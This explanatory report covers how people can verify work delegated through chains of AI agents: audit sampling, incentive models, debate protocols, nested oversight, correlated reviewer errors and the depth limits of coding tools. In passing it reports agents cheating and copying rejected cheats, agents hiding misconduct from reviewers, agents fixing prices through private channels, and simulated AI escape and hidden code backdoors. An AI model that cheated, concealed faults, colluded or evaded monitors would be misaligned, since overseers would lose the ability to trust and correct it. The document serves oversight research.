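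Large invoices matter more than small ones, so auditors often make an item's chance of selection proportional to its value. To draw 60 items from the $1 million account, an auditor can list the invoices in order, start at a random dollar, and pick the invoice containing each 16,667th dollar from there. An invoice for $50,000 is then almost certain to be in the sample, and one for $100 has a 0.6% chance. If all the selected invoices are right, at most about 5% of the money is misstated. For the heat-pump report, the person could weight each region by its sales. The weights should come from an independent source, since an agent that understated its region's sales would also reduce its chance of being checked.

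If an error in one item could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement, the auditor examines that item regardless of the sample. Sampling recorded items also cannot reveal missing ones. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor samples shipping documents and looks for the matching entries in the accounts. Likewise, to check whether the heat-pump report leaves out any regions, a person should sample from a list of regions, not from the report's sections.

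Auditors check less when they have other reasons to trust the accounts. The auditing standard calculates the overall risk by multiplying the chances that an error arises, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's other tests miss it and that the sample misses it. Suppose an error is certain to arise, the controls miss half of such errors and the other tests miss 30%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the sample can then miss the error up to 33% of the time. With a 5% limit on faulty items, the auditor needs a sample of 22 items with no faults, instead of the 59 needed when relying on the sample alone. Multiplying these chances is valid only if each check misses errors independently of the others.

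### Audits of groups

When a company has subsidiaries in many countries, a lead auditor usually signs the opinion on the whole group but relies on other auditors for some subsidiaries. Under ISA 600 (Revised), the international standard for group audits, the lead auditor supervises their work and stays responsible for the opinion. Each subsidiary's auditor also has to work to a lower tolerance for misstatement than the group's.

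If five subsidiaries could each be wrong by $50,000, the group could be wrong by $250,000. Lowering the tolerance to $10,000 each keeps the total to $50,000 but requires more checking. If each subsidiary has an account of $200,000, its auditor needs to check about 60 items without finding an error to support a limit of $10,000, which makes about 300 items across the group. A lead auditor with a single list of every invoice in the group would need only about 60 to support the $50,000 total. In a case like this, auditors would usually set each subsidiary's tolerance between $10,000 and $50,000, because all five are unlikely to be wrong by the maximum in the same direction.

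Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, says that PCAOB's findings on sampling concern how auditors chose the items and whether they had grounds to rely on the company's controls. Inspectors seldom criticise the arithmetic. Auditors may justify a small sample by relying on a control that nobody has tested. The same can happen in a delegation chain if a person reads fewer sections because the agents below are supposed to have checked them.

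Sampling can also fail when the evidence for a checked item is forged, as happened at the Italian dairy company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003. Deloitte led the audit and relied on Grant Thornton for a Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, whose accounts showed €3.95 billion at Bank of America. The money didn't exist, and the bank letter confirming the balance was a forgery. A larger sample would not have helped, because the auditors had already looked at that item and accepted the letter.

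### Delegates that respond to checks

So far, the fault rate has not depended on how often anyone checks. For a delegate that would gain from cheating, it might. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the size of the punishment. Cheating pays only if

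gain > chance of detection × loss if detected.

If a delegate gains 5 by cheating and loses 20 if caught, checking just over 25% of its work is enough to deter it. If it would lose 100, checking just over 5% is enough. Checks cost money and threatening a penalty costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy seems to be rare checks with the heaviest penalty the delegate can pay. If all it can lose is a deposit of 20, threatening to take 100 deters it no more than threatening to take 20.

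Sampling works if the principal commits to a rate of checking and keeps to it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses this case, assuming that the agents respond in the way that is worst for the principal. It finds that larger penalties or cheaper audits never make the principal worse off.

The result changes if the auditor decides each time whether a check is worthwhile. Economists call this an *inspection game*. If the delegate never cheats, the auditor has no reason to check. If the auditor never checks, the delegate has every reason to cheat. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, the only equilibrium is for both to act at random, with

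share of honest work = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

share of work audited = gain from cheating / loss if detected.

Suppose a catch earns the auditor 10, an audit costs 2 and false alarms cost nothing. The delegate is then honest 80% of the time. If the delegate gains 5 by cheating and loses 20 when caught, the auditor checks 25% of the work. Doubling the loss to 40 halves the checking to 12.5%, but the delegate still cheats 20% of the time, because that rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs. To reduce cheating, the principal has to change the auditor's incentives. Doubling the reward for a catch, or halving the cost of an audit, raises honest work to 90%.

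The delegate's own report can determine when to check. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, a borrower knows what a project earned, but a lender has to pay to find out. If the lender can't check at random, the best contract is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender investigates only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. If that happens with one loan in ten, the lender pays to investigate one loan in ten.

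A lender doesn't need to investigate a full payment because it can count the money. Similarly, when an AI is asked to factor a large number, only a report of failure needs a closer look, because a correct answer is easy to check. A market report is different because its faults aren't obvious on delivery.

### Checkers who stop checking

In a long chain, the checkers are delegates too, and they have fewer faults to find as the work improves. Suppose a checker is paid only for finding faults and each check takes 20 minutes. The reward for finding a fault has to be worth more than 100 minutes of the checker's time if one section in five is faulty, and more than 333 hours if one in 1,000 is. Otherwise, a checker who cares only about the reward will approve everything unread.

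Loi Luu and colleagues named this the *verifier's dilemma* in a 2015 study of cryptocurrencies. In these systems, computers called miners race to add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and are supposed to check the earlier ones. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) explains that miners may skip long checks to get ahead. The network can then agree on an incorrect ledger. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) gives the example of a split in the Bitcoin network in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole system.

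That paper introduces TrueBit, a system in which people pay others to run computations and anyone can earn money by exposing a wrong result. To give checkers a reason to keep checking, TrueBit deliberately puts errors into some results and pays a jackpot to a checker who finds one. If 5% of results contain a planted error, a 20-minute check is worthwhile when the jackpot is more than the checker would otherwise earn in 400 minutes, even if there are no other errors.

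*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots with a requirement that several participants each submit a result, so that none could stay silent. A step-by-step search like the one in refereed delegation would settle any disagreement. This makes it harder to skip the work, but several participants have to run every computation.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors a checker missed, because the principal knows where the planted ones are. If a checker finds 75 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is about 75%. If the same checker also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about 40, so about ten are still in the work. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

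The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. Changing a digit in a sales figure is easy, but inventing a plausible misjudgement about the Polish market takes skill. The principal also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the work, which in a tree of agents means before another agent copies the error into a summary.

### What a penalty means for an AI system

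Deterrence works only if the delegate has something to lose. An AI agent typically has no money of its own, and a new copy may have no memory of what happened to the previous one.

During training, a penalty can work directly, by making the model less likely to repeat what it did. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in this sense, which doesn't require the model to think about rewards. They trained one agent to write code and another to check it, both using a small model, and kept adjusting the rewards for both. This produced up to 52% fewer false answers than their best alternative.

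A principal who rents a model usually can't retrain it, but can try stern or encouraging words instead. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found no detectable effect from such words in an experiment with 240 runs. Changing the resources the agents had to work with raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that resources help, but it doesn't show that agents will work to earn them. Su proposes making an agent's future resources and permissions depend on verified results. In a simulation, this lowered the rate of cheating from 33% to 12%, but Su designed the simulated agents to respond to incentives.

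Publicizing a rejected cheat may even encourage others to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, agents could see what their teammates had submitted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down, although Becker's theory suggests that a rejected cheat should deter others. The cheating also carried over to new problems. These agents apparently treated a rejected submission as an idea to try, so deleting it from the shared record is safer than leaving it there as a warning.

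A penalty is more likely to work on the company that supplies the agent, because the company has money and a reputation to lose and can retrain the model. The principal's practical sanctions are to withdraw the agent's permissions or stop using it. Either step limits future damage whether or not the agent responds to incentives.

### What sampling misses

Some errors are too costly to ignore but so rare that any affordable sample would probably miss them. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 destroys a customer database, costing $10 million. The expected loss is $100 per run, which may be more than the run is worth. A sample of 300 runs would contain no such failure 99.7% of the time. It would take about 300,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

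*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many runs they came from, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents misbehave.

When an action can't be undone, a check afterwards comes too late even if the sample includes it. A reviewer who found the deleted build file the next day could only report the loss. Following the auditors' rule for very large items, a person can approve every irreversible action in advance and sample the rest. If 2% of an agent's 10,000 actions are deletions, payments or publications, and each approval takes a minute, the approvals take about three hours and 20 minutes. But somebody has to decide which actions need approval,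 and an agent may do irreversible damage with one that nobody thought to include.

Faults may also be in places where nobody looks. If an agent knows that the person always reads the first section of each batch, or never opens the spreadsheets behind the text, care in the parts the person checks is not evidence of care elsewhere. The person should draw the sample only after the agent submits the work, as with the coin tosses in Freivalds' check.

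Random selection doesn't help if the agent has hidden the fault well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and did something to avoid detection. The 3/*n* rule applies only to faults that a reviewer would recognise. If the reviewer can't see a certain kind of fault, 30,000 items that pass review are no better evidence of its absence than 30, and the reviewer would still miss it after checking every item.

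## Can AI systems check one another's work?

Sampling reduces the number of items a person has to judge, but not the time each one takes. For work that ordinary software can't check, such as a market assessment or a legal contract, the fastest checker is usually another AI model, which can read a section in seconds and list possible faults. A person still has to decide whether those faults are real, and the checker may miss the same faults as the model that did the work.

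### Settling one disputed step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because one system breaks its case into smaller claims and the opponent picks one to attack. The first system then breaks that claim down, and the process repeats until the dispute is about something the judge can settle directly.

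*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and another objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a library, a package of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge looks up the version and does not have to read the rest of the code.

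In the heat-pump report, three such choices lead from the whole report to one of its 125 sections. The judge then spends 20 minutes checking that section instead of 42 hours checking all of them. A report with 3,125 sections would take five choices but still only 20 minutes of checking, so a longer report adds almost nothing to the judge's work. However, finding that one section is sound shows only that the opponent's objection was wrong. Confidence in the other sections depends on the opponent having attacked the weakest point in the report. To encourage that, training gives each side a reward equal to the other's loss.

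The 2018 analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of work to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption. In their simplest protocol, one debater does the task and writes down every step, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes *T* steps and each question for the judge has length *l*, the costs are roughly:

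- *T* log *T* for the honest debater, slightly more than doing the task;
- *l* log *T* for the judge;
- a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is.

The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

Interactive proofs save a similar amount of verification work with a single prover, but their main theorems fail when some steps are human judgements instead of calculations. Competition between two debaters overcomes this limitation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for single-prover protocols that can also handle such steps.

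The theorem has demanding assumptions. A patient enough reader must be able to verify the whole argument, and the debaters must predict human judgements very accurately. The judge's answers count as correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some kinds of question.

People also disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In one example, a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn excludes a study because it predicts that 75% of people would find the study flawed. If its opponent disputes the prediction, a group of people vote, and the first model wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

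The number of votes this takes grows with *K*², where *K* measures how far small errors in individual judgements can shift the final answer. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, *K* is about 1,000 and *K*² is a million, whereas asking people about every step once would take only 1,000 judgements. The method saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million votes on the disputed step. A fixed number of judgements can therefore still be enormous, although a practical version could accept much less certainty. About 100 votes are enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of people who would give a particular answer.

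People vote only while the models are in training. Once the models are in use, no person takes part, and the system accepts the first model's work unless the second flags a problem. Any error the second model misses is therefore accepted.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Sometimes the second model can detect that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020.

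Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent finds the factor 89 and challenges the claim about the range that includes it. Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no publicly known method could find them in a reasonable time. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. It has a one in ten chance of guessing the right range, and then it has to guess again among ten smaller ranges, so its chance of guessing right at three levels in a row is one in 1,000.

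If the number were prime, the debate would look the same to the judge, because the opponent would again fail to find a false claim. So the judge can't treat that failure as evidence that the argument is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments of this kind also arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them. A long market forecast could have the same defect. A reviewer may be sure that the total is too high without being able to say which of 500 assumptions is responsible.

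Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the first debater to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. For the 600-digit number, a list of every possible factor would be too long to write, so the debater can't make the argument. This method takes a lot of extra writing. A coding agent, for example, would have to explain why every part of its program works, including the parts that nobody questions.

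*Prover–estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the short arguments but changes what the second debater has to do:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each of them is to be true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen claim, and a person judges the last one.
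5. In each round, the prover gains if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one, by an amount equal to the error in the estimate.

For the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a 90% chance of being free of factors. Suppose the prover picks a range and says 90% is too low. Nine times in ten it is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can now reject the argument as a whole without finding the false claim, and the prover can gain on average only by knowing something the estimates leave out.

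Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing to any dishonest prover using a fixed multiple of the prover's computing power. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so *ρ* is 4. A conclusion that needs all five of its parts to be true has a *ρ* of 5.

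The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable. This raises the false-rejection rate but not the escape rate, which is the safer kind of error. It would still rule out some ordinary work. The claim "most regional markets grew" is stable if a large majority did, but "all 125 figures are right" depends on every figure.

Deeper debates require far more computation in this protocol, though not from the judge. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for a debate of depth *d*. With a *ρ* of 4, it falls from 1/16 at depth one to 1/256 at depth three and 1/4,096 at depth five, which weakens the training signal. The estimator's errors must also be smaller than this reward, and the computation it needs grows with the inverse square of the error allowed. Each extra level therefore multiplies the computation by at least 16. For a debate three levels deep with five claims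 at each level, the formula gives about 97 billion calls to the prover, multiplied by the length of the question and an unspecified constant. A trained estimator may need far fewer calls than this worst-case upper bound, but the guarantee itself is impractical for a report with 125 sections.

The first version of the main theorem also had an error because it used the wrong definition of stability. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

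### How many levels of weaker models checking stronger ones?

A judge who is much weaker than the debaters may not understand even the last step. One response is to use models of intermediate ability, so that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this *nested scalable oversight* and calculate how many levels work best.

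They treat each check as a game between a guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and an opponent that tries to get away with it. Every model gets an Elo score in each role, as chess players do. If the guard's score is *E*_G and the opponent's is *E*_H, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Researchers had language models play four games and compared their scores with their general ability, taken from a public ranking based on which chatbots' answers people prefer. A guard, the model that checks another, wins half the time when the two have equal scores and one game in 11 when its score is 400 points lower. The researchers fitted lines relating game scores to general ability and used them to calculate how often a chain of checks would succeed if the final model were 400 points above the first guard, with the best number of levels for each game.

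| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malfunction hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is barely better than a coin toss. All four results get worse or stay flat as the gap widens.

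Adding levels has two opposite effects. Each guard faces an opponent closer to its own ability, but every check has to succeed. In the simplest case, skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability. Let *D* be the total gap, *n* the number of levels and *a* the guard's advantage over an opponent of equal ability. The chance that all the checks succeed is then

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*.

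| Levels | Gap 400, no advantage | Gap 400, advantage 400 | Gap 1,000, advantage 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 13% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 48% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% | 19% |

If guards have no advantage, a single check is best, because extra levels of checking only add chances to fail. If catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it, the best number is two levels for a gap of 400 points and five for a gap of 1,000. Even a very large advantage doesn't justify many more, because the best number approaches one level for every 174 points of the gap as the advantage grows.

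The measured games mostly follow this pattern. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, guards gain more from general ability than their opponents do, so the best number of levels of oversight rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gain more, and two levels are best within a middle range of gaps, while a single check is best beyond it. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their hidden malfunctions worked as planned, though those that worked were no harder to spot.

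Engels and colleagues didn't run a whole chain of checks. They measured single checks and multiplied the probabilities, which leaves out errors that carry over from one level to the next. They also told the models to misbehave and used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The trade-off between smaller gaps and more chances to fail doesn't depend on which models are used.

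### Reviewers that miss the same faults

Multiplying probabilities is also valid only if checkers err independently. Catalini and colleagues, who assume that AI checkers share blind spots, warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence". If they are right, a principal who sees several models approve a piece of work will trust it more than it deserves.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. A reviewer that checks work by comparing it with its own answer will therefore approve any mistake it also makes. Models that graded others this way overrated those less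 accurate than themselves.

False confidence is clearest when a whole panel agrees. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

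Kohli measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The nine judges had a *φ* of 0.39. At that level the second judge adds 0.44 of a vote and the third about 0.25. All nine are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. Rewording the question hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

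People disagree about many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the nine judges were also worth only two votes on another test, where they picked the better of two responses and each item had a fixed answer.

A principal who wants to catch faults can send work back whenever any one reviewer objects, without waiting for a majority. Suppose, as before, that 10% of pieces are faulty, each reviewer misses 10% of the faulty ones, and the principal tolerates a 5% chance of any undetected error. With one reviewer, that limit allows four pieces. The table shows what a second and a third reviewer add, depending on how correlated the reviewers' misses are.

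| Correlation | Faults that two reviewers miss | Pieces allowed | Faults that three reviewers miss | Pieces allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 46 | 0.1% | 461 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 13 | 1.6–2.8% | 16–29 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 10 | 2.7–4.2% | 11–16 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 7 | 4.5–5.9% | 7–10 |
| 0.80 | 8.2% | 5 | 7.4–8.2% | 5–6 |

The results for three reviewers are ranges because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more. The lower miss rates apply if faults vary gradually in how hard they are to notice. The higher ones apply if a few faults are invisible to every reviewer and the reviewers miss the rest independently, in which case a third reviewer adds almost nothing.

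In a tree with a fan-out of 5, two or three reviewers per piece allow a depth of only one if their correlation is 0.39. Three independent reviewers would allow a depth of three. Extra reviewers also reject more good work. If each wrongly rejects 10% of sound pieces, three independent reviewers will send back 27% of them.

Catalini and colleagues are therefore right about the false confidence, but they underrate the checking, which still helps. At a correlation of 0.39, a second reviewer cuts the missed faults from 10% to 4.5%. It is dangerous to plan a deep chain as if the two reviewers' errors were independent, which would put the figure at 1%.

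### Different models, tools and information

One remedy is to use different models as reviewers, which helps most when the alternative is to ask the same model again. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated answers from one model, but 0.42 between different models of similar quality. Under the assumptions in the table, the lower correlation raises the number of pieces allowed from five to nine. When Chen compared three answers from one model with one answer each from three models, the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. The models need to be of similar quality because weaker ones can outvote a strong one. On a hard set of questions, a majority vote among three models was typically ten points less accurate than the best of the three.

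Using models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false statements, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

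Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. A principal therefore learns more by testing a particular pair of reviewers on work with known faults than by looking at who made the reviewers. Accuracy also matters more than variety. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers reduced shared mistakes from 13% to 9%, entirely because the readings were more accurate. In the table's terms, one reviewer that misses 3.3% of faults catches as many as two that each miss 10% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.26.

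Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The principal asks both reviewers about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both accept "Poland's sales rose in 2025" and both also accept "Poland's sales did not rise in 2025", they must have both accepted a false statement. On three sets of statements, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and this test alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect an error when both reviewers accept the false version and reject the true one.

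Reviewers with the same instructions and information are likely to think alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents worked together. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name. In another, agents could create anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two programming projects. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

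Giving agents different information creates variety, but a group discussion can waste it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. After a discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A reviewer that checks the heat-pump report against the original Polish statistics and finds an error may drop the objection when three others see no problem. The principal can guard against this by collecting each reviewer's verdict before they talk and following up every objection.

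Agents can also trust a bad source too readily. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't told to expect a liar, but the reports overlapped, so it could have identified the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy held at about 85% for Mythos 5 and fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. A reviewer that relies on the delegate's own account of its sources faces a similar risk.

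The best sign that different approaches find different faults comes from a search for security flaws in 15 software projects. A team of 45 agents shared a forum and could search anywhere, while other agents worked separately on assigned parts of the code. The team found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, with only 12 found by both. However, the team used about four times as much text, and about half of its finds were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. The small overlap therefore reflects where the agents searched as well as how. This is still useful to a principal, because sending two reviewers to different places is an easy way to make their findings differ.

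Independence matters for debate too, because a debater can't attack a flaw it doesn't detect. The two sides must also remain opponents. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, the agents began fixing prices almost immediately if they could talk privately. Without a private channel, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. Sellers profit from colluding, but debaters lack that incentive when one side's gain is the other's loss. That protection disappears if both sides also gain something, such as another contract, when the principal accepts the work.

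Chen found that all 67 models in one test got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or about 5%. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed the same five of 63 programming problems. No vote or choice among the models' answers to these problems could have produced a right one. At least one model got each multiple-choice science question right, but when 79 of the questions were asked without options, every model failed on ten. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, so reviewers might have noticed some of these errors. Still, the results suggest that a panel of any size will miss some errors.

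Tools can help catch faults that both reviewers miss, because the result of running a program or looking up a figure doesn't depend on the models' judgment. Suppose two reviewers with a correlation of 0.39 both miss 4.5% of faults, and opening the original source exposes half of those. The missed share then falls to about 2.3%, and the number of pieces allowed doubles from 10 to 20. Adding a third reviewer instead of the tool would raise that number to between 11 and 16.

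## How deep do working agent systems go, and how much do people review?

Most working agent systems are wide and shallow. One agent splits up the task, a layer of agents below it does the work, and those agents rarely delegate further. That is a depth of two, counting the person's hand-over to the first agent, the same as in the heat-pump report on three countries.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Anthropic's system as of 2025. A lead agent planned a search, gave parts of it to several sub-agents that worked at the same time, and combined their findings. Another agent then matched the report's claims to sources. Anthropic used an AI judge to score the results, but human testers noticed that the agents preferred websites written to rank well in searches over more authoritative ones.

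Since then, the largest teams have gained many more agents but hardly any levels.

### Sixteen agents without a manager

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 experiment in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux kernel.

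No agent was in charge, so all 16 were at depth one. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, so the others would pick a different task. When it finished, it merged its changes into the shared code, and a new session started on the next task.

Software did nearly all the checking. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the agents' working environment, because agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, even the wrong one. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter checks to block such changes.

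The agents could also spend hours running tests, so each had the option of running only 1% or 10% of them. An agent always ran the same sample, which let it see when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents. If all 16 ran a random 10%, each test would have an 81% chance of being in at least one sample.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents. A test suite contains hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure, but compiling the kernel is a single task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. Each run compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by moving more of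 those files to GCC. This resembles the search in refereed delegation, but it depends on having a correct compiler to compare with, and few jobs come with a finished version of what the agents are supposed to make.

### One lead and 999 helpers

In November 2026, Anthropic published a much larger experiment, in which a team of 1,000 agents reproduced September's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the original (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). The team used a third as many output tokens, and its proof is a seventh as long.

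The September agents had a platform built for formalising mathematics and some direction from a researcher. The new team had general-purpose tools: a command line, Lean, a shared code repository, and a database in which agents claimed tasks and left notes. The only structure was one level of delegation between agents. Anthropic told one agent to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the other 999 to expect work from it.

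The lead could not have reviewed that much work, since 28.7 hours divided among 999 helpers is less than two minutes each for the whole run. It didn't have to, because the helpers wrote their proofs in Lean and a mechanical grader checked the ones they submitted. For safety, a separate classifier screened every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

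People had already done some of the planning. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the proof route and 47 lemmas from the September proof. The run is good evidence that a single layer can hold 999 agents when a program checks their work, but this help makes it weaker evidence that a lead agent can plan such a project from nothing.

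Having so many agents in one layer also caused practical problems. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved this.

### How coding tools limit nesting

Ordinary users can build deeper trees than these. In several coding tools, an agent can start sub-agents, which may start their own. *Create custom subagents*, from the documentation for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, gives a default limit of three layers below the main conversation. At the limit, the software removes the tool for starting agents, so a sub-agent has to do the work itself.

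OpenAI's *Subagents* gave a default of one layer of subagents for its coding tool, Codex, in June 2026. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, which documents another agent program, allows up to five layers, a limit users can lower but not raise. The person's hand-over to the main conversation also counts, so the total depth is one more than the number of subagent layers.

| Tool | Layers of sub-agents by default | Depth, counted from the person | Sub-agents running at once |
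|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The companies limit depth for reasons of cost and control. OpenAI warns that raising the limit can turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out", which uses more tokens, time and computing resources and makes the cost harder to predict. OpenClaw lets each agent have five active sub-agents, so a full tree with five layers would contain 3,905 sub-agents, though only eight could run at a time.

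The limits have also changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) introduced nesting in June with a cap of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". In July, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), the company turned nesting off by default and limited the number of sub-agents running at once. By November the default was three layers. OpenAI's documentation from September no longer lists a depth setting for Codex, only a cap on simultaneous agents. None of these documents bases its limit on how often agents make mistakes.

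Agents report up these trees one level at a time. In OpenClaw, each agent receives results only from its direct sub-agents and combines them before reporting upwards. In an interactive Claude Code session, the person gets only the top layer's summary. This structure lets each agent check the reports from the level directly below, but an agent can also pass on a report without reading it.

Claude Code scans every sub-agent's report for text that imitates system messages, which a malicious web page might have planted. It also labels the report as carrying no authority from the user. The scan doesn't check whether the content is malicious or correct.

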